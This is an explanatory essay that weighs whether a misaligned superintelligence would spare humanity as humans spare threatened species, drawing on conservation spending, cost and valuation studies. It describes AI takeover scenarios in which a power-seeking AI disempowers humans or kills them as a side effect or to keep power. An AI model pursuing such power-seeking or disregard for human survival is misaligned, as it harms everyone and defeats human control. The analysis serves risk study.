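# Would a superintelligence preserve humanity as humans preserve endangered species?

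## The argument that an AI would keep humans as humans keep rare species

People debating what would happen if humans lost control of the world to an artificial intelligence sometimes compare humans to endangered species. Humans are far more powerful than any other animal, and they spend a small part of their wealth on saving other species from extinction. Some writers infer that an AI with similar power over humans would treat them in much the same way, since keeping them alive would take almost none of its resources. Other writers think this inference is badly mistaken. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about conservation, on which biologists and economists have gathered decades of evidence.

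A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task. No one has built one yet. A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from what its developers intended. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the central worry about a misaligned superintelligence, which is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were bad, might by default have an incentive to disempower humans. The incentive arises because energy, computers, money and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. An AI takeover occurs when misaligned AI seizes effectively all power from humans. A threatened species is one classed as vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered on the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List.

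An AI that had taken over could kill humans without hating them. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He said on the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2025 that if AIs do not care about people at all, and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to "die as a side effect". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is much less pessimistic overall, but he agrees about that case in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects that the AI's industry would grow until it boiled the oceans or stripped the biosphere for energy and material, killing humans in the process.

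Much therefore depends on whether the AI would be wholly indifferent to humans. An agent has a slight concern for weaker beings if it gives their survival or wishes a very small but nonzero weight.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans have a slight concern for other species, and because of it they preserve many of those species at small cost to themselves.
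2. Preserving humanity would cost a superintelligence a tiny share of its resources.
3. At so low a price, a slight concern is enough to make the superintelligence do it.
4. A superintelligence, even a misaligned one, would probably have a slight concern for humans.
5. What it preserved would be something that humans have reason to want.

The conclusion is that even after a takeover, humans would probably live on in a condition they could accept.

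A superintelligence would preserve humanity if the share of its resources it was willing to give up for that purpose exceeded the share required, so a concern merely above zero is not sufficient. Greenblatt guesses that keeping humans physically alive would probably require well under a billionth of its resources. Most people would call a willingness to give up a millionth or a trillionth negligible, but if exactly a billionth were required, the first would be a thousand times what was needed and the second would fall short by the same factor.

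The premise about what humans have reason to want is easy to overlook, but without it the argument shows only that the AI would preserve something. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a very small motivation to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter.

An extremely small motivation to keep people alive could prevent an AI from killing humans out of indifference, when they are merely in the way. Greenblatt thinks it would be unlikely to prevent many deaths in two other cases. An AI might kill large numbers of people because doing so helped it seize or hold power, or because fulfilling some wish it had about humans amounted to killing them.

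### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, argued in 2023 that humans care a little about what powerless creatures want and that one should not be confident AI systems would care less. He was commenting on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), and he was disputing the confident claim that an AI would care so little about humans either way that it would simply use them for their atoms. He still thought an AI takeover had about even odds of killing billions of people and would probably be a mistake even if it did not.

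Christiano's example was cows, which are in no danger of extinction. He wrote that people care about actual cows getting what they want, and do not merely have tastes about what cows should look like. He called this "kindness", by which he meant the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping existing weak agents get what they want. Soares prefers to call the same quantity "pseudokindness", to avoid the warm associations of the ordinary word.

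Kindness in this sense differs from conservation. A conservationist typically wants a species to survive, and may accept considerable hardship for individual animals to achieve that. Conversely, one commenter in the same discussion wishes chickens well and would spend a large fraction of their own resources to end factory farming, but would not mind a future with no chickens. The record of conservation therefore supports Christiano's view only indirectly. It can show that a powerful species makes sacrifices for weak ones, but not whether that species does what they would ask for, which may matter more for humans facing a superintelligence.

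Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the AI model Grok, drew the comparison with a threatened species in a 2026 interview. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that humans try to understand the universe without expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that "we actually have made protected zones for chimpanzees", and that humans could exterminate them but have chosen not to. When Patel asked whether this was the best humans could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation.

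Musk's argument shares only some of the five premises. He agrees that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity, since eliminating it would gain the AI very few extra robots or solar cells. But he relies on curiosity rather than concern. He argues that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would find humans more interesting than rocks and would want to see what became of them. Patel objected that humans might be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. This objection seems right, because a curious agent has a reason to keep whatever it finds most informative, and that may not be people living as they wish to live.

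Musk had earlier used the same animals as a warning. When *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates, he told Axios, "it pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat", and few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain. His two remarks are consistent, because humans crowded chimpanzees out of most places and then protected some of what was left.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares reject the argument in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call this sort of reasoning by analogy "a kind of wishful thinking" and object mainly to the premise that a superintelligence would probably care slightly about humans. They expect an AI to end up with strange and complicated desires of its own, and they regard the human wish to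 preserve nature as one more accident of human psychology.

Even if an AI somehow acquired a drive to preserve, they dispute that humans would want what it preserved. That drive would be mixed up with all its others, much as the human wish to preserve species is mixed up with a preference for attractive ones. The AI might breed a new kind of human with loneliness or music edited out. Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, describes caring about people in the right way as "a narrow target".

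### An analogy from one case

The argument draws an analogy from a single observed case. Humans are the only species known to have gained overwhelming power over all the others on its planet, and they deliberately preserve some of them. The analogy is relevant to some of the argument's premises, but not to the claim that preserving humanity would take few resources, which depends on physics and engineering. Keeping eight billion people alive would take the same amount of energy even if every conservation programme on Earth had failed.

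The analogy matters most for the claim that a superintelligence would probably have a slight concern for humans. Soares, trying to restate Christiano's reasoning fairly, said roughly that some care for the wishes of other creatures arose in the only minds anyone has observed, so one might start with about a 50% chance that it will arise again. Pointing out how much this care owed to the peculiar history of humans might lower the chance to 10%, but should not lower it to 0.1%.

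That reasoning is sound but limited. One case proves that something is possible and makes it hard to argue that it is extremely rare, but it doesn't show whether the true rate is nearer to 5% or 80%. The starting figure of 50% is a convention for situations in which people know very little. The comparison also depends on how closely the process that produces an AI's aims resembles the one that produced human concern for other species, and studying wildlife reveals nothing about how an AI acquires its aims.

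The human record also bears on two other premises. People have let species die out that they cared somewhat about and could have saved with few resources, which counts against the claim that slight concern is enough when preservation requires little. They have also kept species going in many different ways, some of which no human would choose for humanity, and this bears on whether people would want what an AI preserved. Anyone who uses the analogy has to account for the extinctions as well as the rescues. Musk's two remarks about apes show how easy it is to consider only half of the record.

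The argument's conclusion could still be true even if humans turned out to be poor conservationists. If people saved other species only when they profited by it, the premise about human concern would be false, and we would lose the main evidence that a slight concern arises in powerful minds. But an AI might still have such a concern for an unrelated reason, for instance because its developers had tried to train it in and partly succeeded. Greenblatt also allows that an outside party, such as an alien civilisation that cared about human survival, might pay the AI to keep people alive. Human conservation is not evidence for or against that possibility.

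### Two arguments that resemble it

People often conflate this argument with two others, that space is large and that humans will be useful. The book's *Resources for Chapter 5* rightly lists these as separate questions, because neither involves any concern for humans.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) disputes the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the Solar System contains so much matter and energy. Yudkowsky attributes this claim to effective accelerationists ("e/accs"), who favour rapid AI development. He supposes that the AI builds a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. Earth takes up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy the AI collects by about that fraction. The same fraction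 of the $170 billion that Yudkowsky ascribes to the French businessman Bernard Arnault is about $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault does not give $77 to a cause merely because he can afford it.

Yudkowsky argues that even if an AI could be content with much less than the whole Sun, AI companies would not settle for such an AI. If one of their systems escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would count it as a failure and build another. Among many superintelligences, he expects at least some to want all the sunlight they can get.

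None of this counts against the argument from conservation, and Yudkowsky does not claim that it does. He notes that for the story to end well for humans, the AI must at some point care about them. If it did, he adds, the Solar System would not even need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping everyone's body running would take 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone. One of the argument's firmest opponents thus accepts that keeping humanity would take few resources. Without the premise that the AI cares about humans, all that remains of the argument from conservation is the claim that space is large, which does not support the conclusion that the AI would keep them.

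If humans were useful to an AI, it would have a selfish motive to preserve them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of bees. Bees can be a nuisance, and humans could eradicate them if they thought it worth the trouble, but they protect bees because bees pollinate plants. The essay uses this example to argue that an arrangement can benefit both sides even when one is vastly more powerful.

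A more general version of the argument relies on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two invented countries. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Sylvania makes only hotdogs, Freedonia makes mostly buns, and they trade, Freedonia gets the same food for 25 hours of work and Sylvania for 45. Both gain, although Freedonia is better at making both goods.

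The law, however, assumes that both parties continue to exist, and it does not guarantee that the weaker party can produce enough to support itself. After cars spread, many horses' work was worth less than their hay, and their owners sent them to the glue factory. A purely self-interested superintelligence would compare what humans could produce with their land and sunlight to what it could produce with the same resources, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans produced more.

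The argument from conservation needs evidence that people are at least slightly concerned for other species, because such concern would not end when something more useful came along, as protection based on usefulness would. Some spending on wildlife brings people pollination, fish or income from tourists, and an entirely selfish species might spend that money too. Only what people give up for species that bring them no such return counts as evidence for the first premise.

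## What humans spend on other species

Christiano thought that humans would collectively devote far more than a millionth of their resources to protecting what weak creatures want. Nobody measures kindness in this sense, but economists and conservation bodies estimate how much money goes to wildlife, and their figures allow a rough test of his claim.

Applying the test requires a figure for the world's resources. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) equates $571 billion with 0.5% of global gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. That puts world GDP at about $114 trillion, and a millionth of it at about $114 million. Because IISD rounds its percentage, the true total could be about a tenth higher or lower. This hardly matters, since the estimates of spending differ by a factor of nearly three thousand.

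### Is it more than a millionth?

The largest estimate comes from the United Nations Environment Programme. Its *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) puts 2023 spending on what it calls nature-based solutions at $220 billion, or about 0.19% of world GDP. Governments supplied about 90% of the money.

Much of this money serves people. UNEP's definition covers protecting, restoring and sustainably managing ecosystems in ways that address social and economic problems and benefit both human well-being and biodiversity. The total therefore includes $66 billion that governments spent at home on sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, and about $15 billion each on wastewater and pollution. A city that restores a wetland to keep storm water out of its streets may help herons, but it would have a reason to do so even if nobody there cared about them. The biggest private item, at over $7 billion,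 is biodiversity offsets, which are little evidence of generosity because they compensate for damage that development projects do elsewhere.

Domestic government spending on biodiversity and landscapes, about $82 billion or 0.072% of world GDP, is more relevant to the argument. This spending also benefits people, who visit parks and drink water from protected catchments. UNEP estimates the figure from broad categories in government budgets.

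An older and narrower estimate covers major conservation programmes, including the management of existing reserves. *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* puts their cost at $21.5 billion a year in the late 2000s, but describes all such estimates as subjective and broad. The sum is about 0.019% of today's world GDP, and was a larger share then, when the economy was smaller.

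The smallest figure comes from Benoit Guénard and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, who compiled 14,566 projects to conserve particular species or groups of species between 1992 and 2016. According to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*, these projects received $1.963 billion over the 25 years from 37 governments and non-governmental organisations. That is about $79 million a year, or 0.7 millionths of today's world GDP. The share was probably a little over a millionth at the time, because the world economy was much smaller for most of that period. The University of Hong Kong's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* compares the money to 0.3% of NASA's annual budget.

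| What the figure counts | Dollars a year | Millionths of today's world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All nature-based solutions, 2023 | 220 billion | 1,900 |
| Domestic public spending on biodiversity, 2023 | 82 billion | 720 |
| Major conservation programmes, late 2000s | 21.5 billion | 190 |
| Sample of species projects, average for 1992–2016 | 79 million | 0.7 |

The Hong Kong figure is best treated as a minimum, because it covers only a sample of projects and leaves out most of the cost of running reserves, which was already about $6 billion a year in the late 1990s.

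Christiano's number therefore looks safe as a claim about conservation, though these figures cannot confirm it as a claim about kindness in his sense. Someone who thinks that people protect nature almost entirely for their own benefit would have to hold that less than one dollar in 190 of the spending on major conservation programmes reflected any concern for the species themselves. That is possible but a strong claim. National figures also support Christiano's number. *The current state, opportunities and challenges for upscaling private investment in biodiversity* covers Europe, which it ranks with Latin America as the region spending the smallest share of its national budgets on biodiversity. Even there, it puts British public spending on conservation at about £700 million a year, or 310 millionths of GDP.

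Budgets also leave out part of what people give up. If a government bans logging in a forest, the owner loses the timber, but no conservation budget includes that loss. The share would be quite different if measured by area instead of money, because governments have agreed to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030.

### What it would cost to save them

The cost of keeping threatened species alive determines whether a millionth, or even a thousandth, is enough. McCarthy and colleagues (2012) tried to estimate that cost for the whole world in *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets*.

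They started with birds, the group that biologists know best. They took 211 threatened species, about a fifth of all threatened birds, and asked experts how much money had recently been spent on conserving each one and how much it would cost to move it down one category of extinction risk on the Red List within ten years. They then estimated that cost for the remaining threatened birds, using a statistical model based on the size of a bird's breeding range, how much it depended on forest, and the economies of the countries where it bred.

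The median estimated cost was $848,000 per species per year. By comparison, the 25 threatened birds that conservationists moved to a lower threat category between 1988 and 2008 had cost a median of $219,000 a year. Those birds may have been easier cases, since 76% of them lived on oceanic islands, compared with 35% of threatened birds in general, and island birds tend to have small ranges.

The total for all 1,115 threatened birds in the analysis was $1.23 billion a year if every species needed its own programme, or $875 million if programmes for species living in the same places could share costs. Funders were paying about 12% of what was required, which implies that they spent between $105 million and $150 million a year on threatened birds, or about a millionth of today's world GDP.

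McCarthy and colleagues extended the estimate to other species using data from New Zealand, where conserving a threatened bird cost 4.2 times as much as conserving the median non-bird species. They applied that ratio worldwide and estimated that conserving all species then known to be threatened would cost $3.41–4.76 billion a year. This estimate is weaker than the one for birds because it assumes that New Zealand's relative costs hold everywhere.

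Protecting places costs far more than looking after particular species. McCarthy's team estimated that protecting and managing all the important land sites for wildlife would cost $76.1 billion a year, mostly to acquire land or compensate the people who would otherwise farm it. This overlaps with the cost of looking after particular species, since many species benefit from the same reserves, and the combined total is about $78 billion. The team noted that this was less than a fifth of what consumers spent on soft drinks.

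These are historical estimates, in 2012 dollars. More recent global figures are higher, but they don't update these estimates because they cover more than keeping threatened species from extinction. *Influence of funding fads and donor interests on international aid*, a study of conservation money in Madagascar, cites $178 billion a year for protecting 30% of the planet and $967 billion for meeting all the targets in the Kunming–Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework. Governments have agreed to mobilise $200 billion. UNEP wants $571 billion by 2030 for climate and land targets as well as biodiversity.

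Two Australian studies from 2025 suggest that the cost of saving a species depends heavily on what "saving" means. In *The estimated cost of preventing extinction and progressing recovery*, Ward, Possingham and colleagues (2025) considered 99 land and freshwater species that Australia treats as priorities. Preventing their extinction would cost about A$15.6 billion a year for 30 years, which the team compares to 1% of Australia's GDP. Moving them down one category of threat would cost A$103.7 billion a year, and getting them off the threatened list would cost A$157.7 billion.

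Preventing extinction costs much less than recovery because a species can avoid extinction if a few populations survive, so managers can concentrate on the places where those populations have the best chance. Recovery usually requires more individuals over a wider area, and managers then have to control foxes, fires or weeds across all of it. No amount of money would take 16 of the 99 species off the list, because they have already declined too far or face threats such as climate change that local managers can't remove.

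*The cost of recovering Australia's threatened species* (Reside, Carwardine and colleagues, 2025) estimates that recovering 1,657 species throughout their habitat would cost A$583 billion a year, a quarter of Australia's GDP. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a realistic conservation budget. Invasive weeds account for 81% of the total because they spread over enormous areas and have to be controlled hectare by hectare. Everything else comes to about A$111 billion, which is less than the A$157.7 billion that Ward and colleagues estimated for delisting only 99 species. The two teams evidently costed the work in different ways, so their totals are not directly comparable.

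Cost estimates depend heavily on method. An earlier Australian study, *Use of surrogate species to cost‐effectively prioritize conservation actions*, estimated that managing every threat throughout the ranges of 73 priority species would cost about $550 million a year. The cheapest aim in Ward and colleagues costs more than 25 times as much, for only a third more species. The gap between Ward and colleagues and the global bird study is even larger. Moving a species down one category costs about A$1 billion a year on average in Ward and colleagues, against roughly US$1 million for a threatened bird. Some of that difference is probably real, since Australia's priority species face threats spread across a continent, but it is hard to believe that all of it is.

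Australia spends less than even the low estimates of what is needed. *Conservation genomics within government led conservation planning* gives A$122 million as its best estimate of what all Australian governments together spent on threatened species in 2018/19. That is about 50 millionths of GDP, well above Christiano's threshold, but less than 1% of what Ward and colleagues think it would take to prevent extinctions among the 99 priority species alone.

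### Spending compared with damage

People also spend money on things that harm other species. According to UNEP, $7.3 trillion went into activities that directly damage nature in 2023, over 30 times the amount that went into nature-based solutions. Public subsidies made up $2.4 trillion of this, nearly half of it for fossil fuels. The other $4.9 trillion was private finance, mostly for utilities, industry, energy and basic materials. The total equals about 6.4% of world GDP, but this only gives a sense of scale because loans and share purchases are not part of GDP.

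People spend hundreds of times more than a millionth of their resources on helping other species, but they seem to spend even more in ways that harm those species.

The two figures cannot simply be subtracted, because UNEP's $7.3 trillion is the amount of money flowing into damaging activities, not the value of the damage. A dollar spent guarding a bird's last nesting site can matter far more to that species than a dollar lent to an electricity company. The larger figure also doesn't show that people are indifferent to wildlife, since governments subsidise diesel because voters want cheap fuel, and hardly anyone wants animals to die as a result.

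Gross spending is the right measure of whether humans have a slight concern for other species, because it shows what they are prepared to give up. The damage humans do matters more to how those species fare under human power. Most of that damage is a side effect of people pursuing other aims, which is how Soares and Greenblatt expect an indifferent AI to kill humans. A superintelligence could likewise spend a thousandth of its resources on human welfare while its industry made the planet uninhabitable. The argument from conservation therefore works only if the AI's concern for humans restrains its other activities, which a separate budget for helping them would not guarantee.

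### What the money buys

Conservation spending keeps some species in existence. *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021), by Bolam, Mair and colleagues, gives a detailed estimate of how many bird and mammal species would probably have died out in the wild between 1993 and 2020 if all conservation work had stopped in 1993.

Unless it survived only in captivity, a candidate species had to have numbered fewer than 250 mature individuals at some point since 1993, to face a continuing threat, and to have received some help. After specialists reviewed the evidence, 39 birds and 21 mammals remained. Using the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert judgement, 28 panellists for birds and 26 for mammals independently estimated the chance that each species would have gone extinct without help. They saw one another's anonymous answers, discussed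 the species by telephone, and could then revise their estimates.

Conservation prevented the extinction of an estimated 21–32 bird species and 7–16 mammal species. The low figures include only species for which the median estimate was at least 90%, and the high figures include all those above 50%. Both also include nine species that survived only in captivity for at least part of the period. Another 15 bird and mammal species went extinct over the same years, or probably did, so without conservation the number of extinctions would have been 2.9–4.2 times as high.

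Nobody can observe what would have happened without conservation, and the estimates came from conservation experts who also wrote the paper and might be inclined to think well of their field. But the study covers only birds and mammals, so the full number of rescues must be higher. Preventing an extinction by 2020 is also a modest success, since the count includes the vaquita, a small porpoise with only six known individuals left in 2018.

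*Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the act has prevented about 291 extinctions since 1973. Four species have been confirmed extinct after receiving its protection, another 22 may be extinct, and 39 have fully recovered. The researchers work for the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for endangered species, and their estimate depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the act. But with so few confirmed extinctions, it is hard to dismiss the law as useless.

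*The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer et al., 2024) examines more broadly whether conservation works better than doing nothing. It combines 186 studies containing 665 trials, each of which compared a conservation measure with a suitable case where nobody had acted. In two-thirds of cases, the measure improved biodiversity or slowed its decline. Measured comparisons like these are better evidence than expert opinion. The result may still somewhat overstate how well conservation works, since people are more likely to study and publish projects that went well, and a species that declines more slowly may still disappear.

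Some measures had unintended results. Good Good Good's *New study* reports that protected areas off New South Wales ended up with fewer seahorses because octopuses and other predators had multiplied there. Newer projects tended to do better than older ones, possibly because conservationists are learning from such cases.

It is much harder to say how many species a given amount of money saves. Bolam and colleagues did not know the cost of the work that had saved the species they studied, and this is typical. *What is the Price of Conservation?* found that only 13.3% of studies testing conservation measures reported any costs. The evidence shows that conservation can prevent extinctions and that humans spend far more than a millionth of their output on it, but not how many more species a larger budget would save.

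Help does not reach every species close to extinction. *Inevitable fates?* examined 141 bird and mammal species whose wild populations had fallen below 50 at some point after 1950. Conservationists had given 80 of them some kind of attention, but only 51 had received direct help, such as extra food, nest boxes, captive breeding or the removal of predators.

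## The value people place on a species existing

Economists separate people's motives for spending money on conservation by asking what a person gains when a species survives. Someone who catches salmon or watches whales gets use value from them. Option value is what people would pay to keep a possible future use open. The website Ecosystem Valuation gives the example of a person who hopes to visit the Alaskan wilderness one day and would pay to keep that option. Bequest value is what people would pay so that future generations can enjoy the species. *Deriving a Benefit Transfer Function for Threatened and Endangered Species* (2018) defines existence value as the value a person gets from knowing that a species lives in its natural habitat, without intending to use it.

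Existence value is the human attitude closest to the slight concern that the argument about superintelligence requires, because a person who holds it wants nothing from the species. Option value, the value of keeping a species in case people need it later, disappears once they are certain they never will. An AI that kept humans only in case they proved useful would likewise lose that reason once it was sure they wouldn't. The textbook chapter *Existence Value* treats option value as an adjustment for uncertainty rather than a separate kind of benefit. Bequest value involves concern for future people, not for the animals.

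### Krutilla's case for counting it

Economists long left such feelings out of their calculations. In 1958 John Krutilla, of the research institute Resources for the Future, and Otto Eckstein compared rival plans for dams in Hells Canyon on the Snake River. They counted electricity, flood control and navigation, but treated the appeal of the wilderness as separate from economic efficiency. In *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, Banzhaf (2016) recounts how Krutilla, a keen outdoorsman, came to regret this.

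The ecologist Aldo Leopold concluded that there was no economic case for protecting most wild species, because hardly any had a commercial use. When such a species is in danger and people love it, he wrote, "we invent subterfuges to give it economic importance". Around 1900, for example, ornithologists who wanted to save songbirds argued on shaky evidence that insects would overrun people if the birds disappeared. This makes it harder to infer motives from budgets, since some of the spending that officials justify by its benefits to people may come from concern for the species.

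Krutilla drew a different conclusion in *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967). If people love a species, its survival already has economic value to them, so they don't need a pretext for saving it. When a dam destroys a canyon, the loss of the canyon is as much a cost of the dam as the concrete. Krutilla called the preservation of unique ecosystems "a significant part of the real income of many individuals", and he included people who valued the "mere existence" of biological variety.

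Krutilla thought that irreplaceable things deserved extra weight. A society can always dam a canyon later but cannot restore it afterward, so it has a reason to hesitate even if few people care about the canyon yet. Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse had found that food and raw materials had not become more costly over time, because technology let industry keep finding substitutes for whatever grew scarce. Nobody manufactures substitutes for a wild canyon, so Krutilla expected development to become less valuable over time while demand for unspoiled nature grew.

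In a shorter article, Krutilla (1967) described how people with a minority taste can be left with nothing. If a public agency decides the fate of each river separately and always favours what most people want, it may eventually dam every river that whitewater canoeists love, although nobody decided to eliminate them all. Krutilla wanted agencies to divide the rivers among different tastes, according to how many people held each taste and how strongly. A single agent could neglect a slight concern in the same way, if it weighed that concern afresh against a stronger desire every time the two conflicted.

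John Muir, the wilderness campaigner who founded the Sierra Club, had held a more radical view. Asked what rattlesnakes were good for, he answered that they were "good for themselves". *Conservation and Preservation*, a chapter on the history of American conservation, takes this to mean, in part, that nature has value whether or not humans value it. Existence value in Krutilla's sense depends entirely on the people who hold it, so rattlesnakes that nobody cared about would have none. The argument about superintelligence needs only Krutilla's kind of value, because even if humans matter in themselves, that would not protect them from an AI that did not care about them.

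### How economists measure it

The knowledge that a species exists has no market price, so economists estimate its value with contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a described public good. Diffendorfer, Loomis and colleagues (2013) applied this method to monarch butterflies in *National valuation of monarch butterflies indicates an untapped potential for incentive-based conservation*. Monarchs breed in the northern United States and southern Canada and winter in Mexico and California. Their winter colonies had been shrinking since 1999.

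The researchers first describe a scenario, which should explain what threatens the species and what the money would achieve. They also specify a payment vehicle, the way people would pay, such as a tax, a higher electricity bill or a donation. The monarch survey described two organisations that protect the butterfly's habitat and asked how much respondents would give them as a one-time donation.

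Researchers can ask for the amount in several ways. With an open-ended question, people state the most they would pay, and with a payment card, they choose from a list of amounts. With a yes/no question, people say whether they would pay a single amount, which the researchers vary at random from person to person. The researchers then work out the average willingness to pay from how quickly the share of people saying yes falls as the amount rises. Yes/no questions tend to produce higher averages than open-ended ones, possibly because some people say yes to be agreeable. The monarch survey used a payment card with nine amounts from $0 to $150, and respondents chose an amount for each of five regions where monarchs live.

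The researchers must then interpret the zeros. Some respondents offer nothing because they don't think the species is worth the money. Others care about it but distrust the organisation or think it unfair to have to pay. Economists call the second kind of zero a protest answer and usually discard it. In the monarch survey, 24.2% of the 2,289 respondents gave protest answers. Since all of these were zeros, discarding them raises the average donation by about a third. Diffendorfer and colleagues calculated average donations with and without them. Discarding protest answers makes sense for finding out whether people care about butterflies, but it exaggerates what a fundraiser could collect.

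The last step is to multiply the average by the number of households. Respondents said they had already spent an average of $7.36 on nectar plants that benefit monarchs, counting those who had spent nothing, which comes to $868 million across 118 million American households. The team estimated future spending on plants the same way, after excluding people with no space or no interest, and also estimated donations. Altogether, they put the value of monarchs to American households at $4.78–6.64 billion as a one-time payment, or about $41–56 per household. Not all of this is existence value, since nectar plants also make a garden more attractive.

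Multiplying by 118 million also magnifies mistakes. The team removed one respondent who reported spending $2,344 on milkweed, the plant that monarch caterpillars eat, because they suspected a typing error. Keeping that answer would have raised average spending on milkweed by about a dollar and the national estimate by about $120 million.

### What households say they would pay

Richardson and Loomis (2009), in *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species*, combined 67 estimates from 31 American studies. Where the surveys asked about yearly payments, the averages ranged from $8 per household for the striped shiner, a small fish, to $241 for Washington State's migratory fish, in 2006 dollars. For one-time payments, the averages ranged from $23 for the Arctic grayling, another fish, to $297 for the bald eagle.

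The highest figures are the least useful for measuring existence value. Washington's migratory fish include salmon, which people catch and eat. That study also used a choice experiment, which asks respondents to choose between packages with different features and prices, and this seems to have added about $200 to the result. The $297 for eagles came from visitors to an eagle reserve, while surveys that asked about yearly payments for eagles averaged $39. Visitors generally offered about 250% more than other households, presumably because they enjoyed seeing the animals as well as knowing that they existed. When a species had no use value, people offered about $40 less for it than for a species with both kinds of value.

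The stated amount also depended on things that had little to do with the animal. People offered less in postal surveys than in interviews, and less in surveys with high response rates. Offers rose by about 8% with each later survey year. People also offered more for charismatic animals and for larger increases in the animal's population.

Richardson and Loomis used these patterns to predict values for species that nobody had surveyed. For example, they predicted that a household would pay about $88 for a 50% increase in sea otters, or $88 million for a million households. When they tested the formula on the studies they already had, its predictions were off by 34–45% on average. That is accurate enough to show whether people claim to care at all, but too rough to decide between protecting otters and building a dam when their estimated values are close.

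*The worth of wildlife* (Subroy, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2019) analysed 109 estimates of what households would pay to conserve a species, from 47 studies in 19 countries. The average was a single payment of $414 per household, in 2016 dollars. At 5% interest, that is equivalent to about $20 a year forever, well within the range of the American yearly figures. Individual estimates ran from $1 to $4,400. Respondents would pay more for threatened species and charismatic ones, but showing them colour photographs made no significant difference.

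A country's wealth also made no significant difference. However, *Deriving a Benefit Transfer Function for Threatened and Endangered Species* reports higher payments in developed countries, so it remains unclear whether concern for other species depends on wealth.

The quality of the underlying surveys is a bigger problem. David Pannell, an economist on Subroy's team, complained in *The worth of wildlife*, on Pannell Discussions, that many surveys never told respondents how likely the species was to die out if nobody acted. Others asked about "protecting" a species without explaining what the threat was or how safe the species would then be. The team excluded many studies because of such faults. Respondents who don't know what they would be buying can still express goodwill towards an animal, but their dollar figures are hard to interpret.

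### Why people pay less than they say

In a later Australian survey, Pannell and his colleagues asked people what they would pay for a programme to take each of 12 threatened animals from almost certain extinction to a low risk of extinction over 20 years. According to Pannell Discussions' *The public's valuation of threatened species protection*, the median willingness to pay was A$60 a year per species, with estimates ranging from A$7 for the Boggomoss snail to A$129 for the numbat, a small marsupial. In a separate choice experiment, 75% of respondents were willing to pay something to prevent extinctions.

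The researchers did not expect people to pay such amounts in real life, but they described the total as "many times higher than required to conserve all of Australia's threatened species". Australian governments spend far less on threatened species, about A$12 a year for each of the country's ten million or so households, which is a fifth of the median offer for a single species.

We can be less sure that these offers would cover the cost of saving every species. Ward and colleagues' later estimate of the cost of keeping just 99 priority species from extinction works out at about A$1,560 a year per household. To raise that much, every household would have to pay A$60 a year for each of 26 species. People who were asked about one animal at a time may not have meant their offers to be added together.

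Some of the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay comes from hypothetical bias, the tendency to name larger sums when nobody will collect them. People may also exaggerate on purpose if they think a high figure will influence policy without raising their own taxes. Opinions are even easier to express when people don't have to name a sum. *Measuring social preferences for conservation management in Australia* (Zander, St-Laurent and colleagues, 2021) found that 70% of 2,430 Australians thought extinction should be prevented regardless of the cost. Few of them can have meant this literally, since it would imply giving up schools and hospitals to save a single species.

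These doubts matter in practice because by the 1980s economists were using existence value to calculate how much companies should pay for environmental damage. *How Much Is God Worth?*, a critical account from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that a panel of leading economists accepted the concept in 1993 but warned that it required great care to prevent misuse.

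Free riding also widens the gap. If other people save the numbat, a person who wants it to exist gets what they want without paying. Someone willing to give A$60 may therefore give nothing and hope that others pay. Krutilla recognised this problem, which is one reason markets provide too little wild nature. Taxes can solve it by making everyone contribute, but no government bills households for the amounts they name in surveys, and people who would pay willingly may never be asked. SESYNC's *The People's Choice*, an announcement of the monarch study, stresses what would happen if even a small percentage of people acted on their stated willingness to pay. If 1% of households did so, they would raise about $48–66 million.

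Because of hypothetical bias, the amounts people state in surveys overstate how much they care, while actual payments understate it because people free ride and no one collects the money. The true figure probably lies between them. If people would really pay only a hundredth of the $8 a year they offered for the striped shiner, they would still give eight cents a year for one obscure fish, which is more than a millionth of a $50,000 household income (five cents). The surveys are therefore decent evidence that many people care at least slightly about species that do nothing for them, but poor evidence of how much they care.

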